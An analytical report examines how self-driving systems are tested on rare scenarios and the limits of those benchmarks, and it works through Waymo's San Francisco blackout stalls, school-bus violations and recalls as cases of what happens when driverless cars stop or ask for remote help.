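Gao and colleagues tested a driving system that pairs a reasoning model with a faster model that controls the car. They used Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 scenarios in 12 simulated towns, and chose 11 scenarios they considered rare and difficult to form a subset called Bench2Drive-LongTail. On this subset, their system's average driving score was 8.0 points higher than that of SimLingo, the strongest earlier system. On all 220 scenarios, the lead was 4.8 points (90.7 against 85.9 out of 100). The largest gains were in scenarios with a construction zone, a traffic accident and a blocked intersection.

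The driving score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence. If the factor for hitting a vehicle were 0.6, a car that finished the route after one such collision would score 60, the same as a car that stopped safely after 60% of the route. Stopping may be the right choice near a wreck, but a reader could not tell from the score alone whether the car had stopped safely or crashed.

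The simulator also gave the system more time than real traffic would. On the researchers' hardware, the system took 2.5 seconds to make each decision, but the simulation required 20 decisions per simulated second, so the simulated traffic must have paused until each decision was ready. In real traffic at 50 km/h, the car would have travelled 35 metres before responding. The team expects standard techniques to make the system faster, but the current version's scores don't show how well a faster one would drive.

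With only 11 scenarios, a few large improvements could account for most of the 8-point lead. The same team built the system and selected the scenarios. The system also trained on data from the same simulator, so scenarios that are rare on real roads may not be very unfamiliar to it.

Closed-loop tests also have more general weaknesses. Simulated camera images look different from real ones, and simulated drivers can yield too readily. Sun and colleagues give the example of a planner that accelerates when it should yield. It may avoid a collision in the simulator because the other car gives way, but a real driver might not.

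### How many of the scenes involve a collision

None of the four tests concentrates on accidents with several parties, and it is not clear that any of them includes a chain collision.

| Test | Scenes used for testing | Type | Best result | Collisions and several parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITScenes LongTail | 400 | Open-loop | 5.1 out of 10 | Includes accidents, grouped with closures and other hand-picked scenes |
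| nuReasoning | 1,000 | Open-loop | 73 out of 100 | No category for collisions, and about 4 clips in the highest range of difficulty |
| FluidTest | 151 | Open-loop | 49% of scenes without an added threat | Sorts the planners' errors, not the number of road users |
| Bench2Drive-LongTail | 11 | Closed-loop | 8 points above the next best system | Includes an accident that blocks a lane |

The figure of 4 clips for nuReasoning is an estimate. Only 0.4% of the whole dataset falls in the highest range, which covers imminent collisions and other extreme hazards, and the researchers kept the proportions similar in the test set. Another 18.3% falls in the next range down, which includes complex interactions between several road users but also hard braking and hidden hazards, so it doesn't give a count of those interactions either.

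The shortage is partly due to how researchers collect scenes. An open-loop test uses a recorded path as its example of good driving, which excludes most accidents that went badly for the recording car. Huang and colleagues also gave clips a low rating if an unusual event didn't change how the recording car drove. This sensibly removes irrelevant events, but it can also remove dangers that the car should have reacted to and didn't, such as a collision in the next lane.

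When crashes do appear in these tests, they are often already over, like the one that blocks a lane in Gao and colleagues' test. Getting around a wreck safely is a useful skill, but we learn almost nothing from it about how the car would handle the second or so between one impact and the next.

### Whether a test score predicts behaviour on the road

Nobody appears to have shown that a better score on any of these tests means fewer crashes. The closest evidence compares one test with another. Wagner and colleagues used SimLingo's drives in Bench2Drive to compare their open-loop score with a closed-loop driving score, which is measured in a simulated world that responds to the car. The correlation was 0.59, which squares to 0.35, so their score accounts for about a third of the variation in the closed-loop score. The average distance from the recorded path accounts for about a fifth. Their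 score is the better substitute for closed-loop testing, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained, and the closed-loop score itself comes from a simulator rather than a real road.

A direct check would be difficult because most of the models in these tests are research systems with no fleet, so there are no real crashes to count. Waymo has a fleet, but at its cars' rate so far, 50 million miles with one version of the software would produce only about four secondary crashes with an injury. If another version had two or six over the same distance, the difference could easily be chance.

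Operators could use more common events instead, such as hard braking and close calls. A company could test both the benchmark and its software by running ten versions of the software through the same set of scenes and checking whether the versions with higher scores later had fewer close calls per million miles. In their survey of reasoning in driving systems, Yu and colleagues also describe the lack of methods for verifying safety in real time as a critical gap.

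### Whether a published test stays unfamiliar

A test of unfamiliar situations loses its value once developers train on similar ones. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model that answers questions about images, got 45% of questions about the risks of alternative actions right before training on the nuReasoning dataset and 82% afterwards. Its score on multiple-choice questions about distances and positions rose from 41% to 92%. Most of the improvement is probably real learning, but the later scores no longer measure how the model handles a new kind of task.

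The same training improved the model's forecasts of other road users' paths, but not enough for an emergency. The average error over five seconds fell from 139 metres to 20, but almost none of the forecasts were accurate to within a metre. One metre is a strict standard, but a taxi facing a skidding hatchback would need roughly that accuracy over a shorter time.

ARC-AGI-3, a test unrelated to driving, gives an idea of how AI models perform before developers have had time to prepare. It places an AI system in small interactive environments without instructions, where it must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, no leading AI model scored more than about 0.5%.

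That result applies only to models of that time. If later models score higher, part of the gain could come from practice on similar tasks. The test is also weak evidence about accidents, because its environments don't change until the system makes its next move, and mistakes injure nobody.

Test designers try to keep their scenes unfamiliar by not publishing them. Huang and colleagues withhold their test clips, and Sun and colleagues have planned paths submitted to a server whose closed set of scenes changes over time. This prevents a model from memorising the answers, but the hidden scenes can still resemble the public ones. In nuReasoning, both sets come from the same cities and have the same mix of scenario types and difficulty.

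Crashes that happen after a model's training ends would be a better source of test cases. Software frozen in 2025 can't have learned from the chain collision on the Scottsdale freeway in February 2026, so a reconstruction of that crash would test it fairly. Each crash would be useful only until developers added it to their training data, but new crashes would keep replacing it. Testers would need the recorded positions and speeds of every vehicle involved, which companies seldom release.

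## What happens when the car stops or asks for help

Supporters of fallback and remote assistance say that a self-driving car does not need to understand an unexpected situation, as long as it can stop safely or ask a person for help. Tests of unfamiliar scenes provide little evidence about this claim, because most of them end after a few seconds of driving. Waymo's cars have done both many times on public roads. During a power failure in San Francisco, they asked for help faster than staff could answer. In Texas and Georgia, cars that had stopped for school buses started moving again too early, at least once because a person gave the wrong answer.

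### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across major roads, and police had to direct traffic by hand. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. A car can do this alone, but it sometimes asks remote staff to confirm its choice. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and says they worked in smaller outages.

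The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many asked for confirmation at once that the staff fell behind, and cars waited at junctions and in traffic lanes for an answer. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state, that its cars had stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times at the peak of the outage. The commission's definition covers only stops in which a car can't proceed without outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest somebody had to retrieve it. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began sending cars back to their depots.

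This figure counts stops, although several accounts report it as more than 1,500 stalled cars. One car could stall at several dark junctions, so the number of cars was probably smaller. If nearly all the stops happened at dark signals, roughly one in five crossings involved a wait of at least two minutes. The share was probably higher at the peak, since the 7,000 crossings cover the whole day.

Each car, taken alone, did more or less what its designers intended, which was to stop and request help when its software was uncertain. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The distinction is useful but incomplete, because software also determines how often a car requests help. Cummings said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that a power cut is "not an edge case" in California. Waymo's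 engineers had foreseen dark signals and given the cars a rule for them, but they had not prepared for so many cars requesting confirmation at the same time.

Some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Remote assistance that handles each car separately wouldn't account for this. An operator could give the third car in a line the right answer, but it would still be stuck until the first car moved.

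### Why enough staff can suddenly be too few

Waymo has 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That could be plenty on a normal day.

In an invented example, all 70 operators are on duty, each request takes a minute to answer, and each car asks for help once every 100 minutes, independently of the others. On average, the fleet then makes 30 requests a minute and keeps 30 operators busy. Because the requests are independent, the number of busy operators typically varies by about the square root of the average, here five or six, so more than 50 would be busy only about 0.03% of the time. A manager with months of such data would reasonably conclude that 70 operators were more than enough.

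Then the lights go out in a city with 1,000 of the cars. Each car there reaches a dark signal every two minutes and asks for confirmation at one in three, so it drives for six minutes between requests. The 2,000 cars elsewhere still occupy 20 operators, who serve them first. The other 50 can answer 50 requests a minute from the dark city, which means that each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer once every 20 minutes. It spends six of those minutes driving and one with an operator, and the rest in the queue:

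waiting time = cars ÷ answers per minute − driving time − answering time

waiting time = 1,000 ÷ 50 − 6 − 1 = 13 minutes

At any moment, about 650 of the 1,000 cars are stopped, waiting for someone to answer their request for help. The company can add staff or have the cars ask less often.

| Operators | Signals at which a car asks | Wait for an answer | Cars waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | one in 3 | 13 minutes | 650 |
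| 100 | one in 3 | 5.5 minutes | 440 |
| 140 | one in 3 | 1.3 minutes | 160 |
| 70 | one in 12 | about a second | hardly any |

Doubling the staff still leaves 160 cars stuck, whereas cutting requests to a quarter of their number clears the queue without adding anyone. However, the cars must then decide correctly by themselves at many junctions where they used to check with staff. Remote help is therefore least available when an event confuses every car at once, and a company has to rely more on its software to get through one.

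This problem is much smaller in an ordinary crash with several parties, because only a few cars ask for help. It would return in an earthquake, or in a storm that caused many crashes in one evening.

### Fire engines and ambulances

The same night, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency crews, according to the county transportation authority's (SFCTA's) summary of a hearing that San Francisco's supervisors held on 2 March 2026. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had started the outage. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually, and first responders moved at least two of those.

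Waymo runs a telephone line that police and fire crews can call to get a car moved. The director of the city's emergency department testified that her staff called it 31 times during the outage and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reports. The surge in requests from the cars had slowed the hotline too, so crews faced delays in reporting stuck cars while the cars were also waiting for help. According to KQED, a deputy fire chief said that even when crews reach the company, remote operators sometimes can't move the car.

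The problem existed before the outage and has continued since. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, had objected to a draft permit for Waymo because it omitted concerns about first responders, citing incidents involving the company's driverless cars in 2023. On 1 March 2026, the day before the hearing, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. These individual cases don't show how often the problem occurs, because nobody has published how many emergency scenes the cars pass without trouble.

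### What has changed since

Waymo says it has updated the whole fleet so that cars receive information about regional outages and can cross dark junctions more decisively. At the hearing, its representatives also described more training for hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to deal with first. The software update moves the company towards the bottom row of the table in the invented example. That is probably the right direction, but it can only be judged in another large outage or a realistic rehearsal. Koopman suggested to Axios that Waymo hold mock disasters at its test sites and invite city officials.

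The representatives would not tell the supervisors how long the cars had obstructed traffic or when the company would have more capacity. They also declined to promise that Waymo's software would use the city's "avoid the area" notices, as the fire and emergency departments had recommended. Without them, a car may not detect that a street is closed until it gets there, as happened with the car that reached police tape in Phoenix.

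California has since tightened its rules. A 2024 state law, AB 1777, required companies to staff a hotline by 1 July 2026 that connects first responders to a person within 30 seconds. The 53-minute wait was more than 100 times that limit. The law also covers electronic boundaries that keep driverless cars away from emergency scenes. In a separate permit case, staff at the state commission asked Waymo for more information, and the company described its procedures for keeping riders safe during disruptions, according to a letter by Huneycutt (2026), a manager at the commission. Meeting the 30-second limit is harder in a blackout than on a quiet day because it takes spare staff who have little to do the rest of the year. Neither the law's deadline nor Waymo's promises show whether the company has those staff.

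### The cars that passed school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, after a media report that a Waymo car had broken this rule in Atlanta on 22 September. By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 more violations. In one, the car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

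Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from impeding buses and other priority vehicles, and these had caused no such problem before the release. Afterwards, the system sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of its way.

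The cars had the right response, which was to stay put, but a second rule overrode it. The second rule is also reasonable. It addresses the problem of driverless cars stopping where they block others, which San Francisco's fire crews would complain about a month after the fix. But making a car more likely to move out of the way means it will sometimes move when it should wait, and it can't tell which to do without understanding why the other vehicle has stopped.

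Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October and installed a software correction in every affected car between 5 and 17 November. On 24 November, Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo filed one on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. The recall formally recorded a repair the cars had already received. According to the filing, the fault was linked to 12 citations and no collisions, and the sensors for avoiding pedestrians kept working as the cars drove past.

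### A wrong answer from Michigan

The Austin district reported a twentieth violation after Waymo said it had fixed the fault, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software following school bus*. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes another violation, on the morning of 12 January 2026, in enough detail to show what went wrong.

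A school bus had stopped on a four-lane street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a question to remote staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth driver went by, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, the driver behind it followed, and nobody crashed.

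In this case the car's first response was better than the human advice. It had stopped, flagged the correct reason as a possibility, and asked a precise question about it. After the agent answered, the car no longer had a reason to stay stopped. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, and its account doesn't include what the agent could see or how long they had to look. At the hearing in San Francisco, a supervisor had worried about Waymo's reliance on operators in the Philippines, but this answer came from an agent in Michigan. The agent who called 911 after the collision in Santa Monica, the NTSB's example of competent help, was also in Michigan.

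Even careful staff will make such mistakes. At the hypothetical rate of 30 requests a minute, people who answered 99.9% of them correctly would still give about 43 wrong answers a day. Most would do no harm, because the car checks for obstacles before it moves, but that check may come late in some cases, such as when there is an unseen child beside a bus. Engineers could reduce the risk by letting one person's "yes" keep the car still but requiring a second look or a retracted stop arm to release it. Cars would then wait longer, and in a blackout those waits would add up.

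### What the fix corrected

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency knew of had happened after the company completed the fix. The agency wants to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

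Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix, but that alone doesn't show that the fix failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the repair was complete, and the period afterwards was much longer. If there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next four, 60% would have come after the fix even though the monthly number fell from 10 to 7.5. Outsiders can't calculate the actual monthly rates because NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which cites the agency's filing.

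The record does show that the problem continued after the fix. The January case suggests one way this can happen. Waymo corrected a conflict between two rules in its software, and then a car passed a bus because of a human mistake. To a bystander, the two violations look the same. A company that fixes one cause may see the same behaviour return from another, and will notice only if it keeps counting how often the behaviour occurs.

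Waymo's own count of citations is a weak measure here because the first violation in its recall filing produced no ticket and schools close for the summer. Still, the absence of citations since March is encouraging and may mean that later updates worked. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) dates one further case to 25 March, more than four months after the original fix.

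William Riggs, who studies self-driving cars at the University of San Francisco, was optimistic when he spoke to KQED in January. He said that the fleet learns as it grows, the company issues patches, and the cars shouldn't make the same error twice. He also said that some of the Austin cases were more complicated than the reports implied and that the Waymo was not always entirely at fault. The evidence since then has supported his optimism less well than his point about the Austin cases. Waymo's correction reached every car within weeks, but the fault had spread in the same way, and stopping for a school bus is a simple, common and fully specified task. Errors in handling a chain collision are harder for engineers to correct because such collisions are complex, rare and not fully specified.

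### When the car doesn't stop

Two other recalls concern cars that should have stopped or stayed out of an area but didn't. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed in May, says that on faster roads a car might slow down but not stop, even after detecting a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross.

In June, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) described cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Some failed to recognise the zone. Others gave too much weight to avoiding different hazards, which resembles the conflict of rules at the school buses. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it understood the causes, and began to resume it on 25 June, according to a later version of the filing (Waymo, 2026). Pulling cars off a type of road is a kind of fallback for the whole fleet instead of a single car, but the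 company can use it only after noticing the problem.

### How much harm a stopped car does

Defenders of the cars have good replies to much of this criticism. A stationary car seldom injures anyone, and the official summary of the San Francisco hearing mentions no injuries from the stalled cars. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the outage itself. Human drivers also block streets and break the rules around buses. Five of them passed the bus in Austin that morning, four before the Waymo did.

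The comparison with human drivers is fair for the school buses, and Waymo's safety board considered human violation rates before deciding on the recall. It works less well for blocked fire engines, because a firefighter can shout at a driver, who will usually move within seconds. An empty car may need a telephone call, which could take most of an hour during the outage. Cars that hesitated at dark junctions also relied on the same 70 people for answers, whereas human drivers decide for themselves.

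The crash rates include only part of the harm caused by stopping in bad places. They count any crash in which somebody runs into a stationary Waymo, but they omit crashes without contact, such as the one on US 101. They also omit harm that isn't a crash, for example if a patient gets worse because an ambulance arrives 40 minutes late.

On present evidence, that omission is too small to cancel the cars' advantage over human drivers. Waymo's cars had about 55 fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than people would have had over the same distance. The San Francisco and Austin reports describe four obstructed emergency responses. Even if each had led to a death, which no source claims, the cars would still have a large advantage. The true number of obstructions is uncertain because no agency collects reports of them as NHTSA does for crashes. Measuring the effects of the delays would require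 comparing hospital and dispatch records with the cars' positions.

The average also doesn't show when such harm would occur. A stuck car usually matters little, but it matters a great deal during a disaster, when many people need rescue and many cars need help. Supervisor Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, told KQED that Waymo's support system was adequate for day-to-day operations but not for disaster preparedness.
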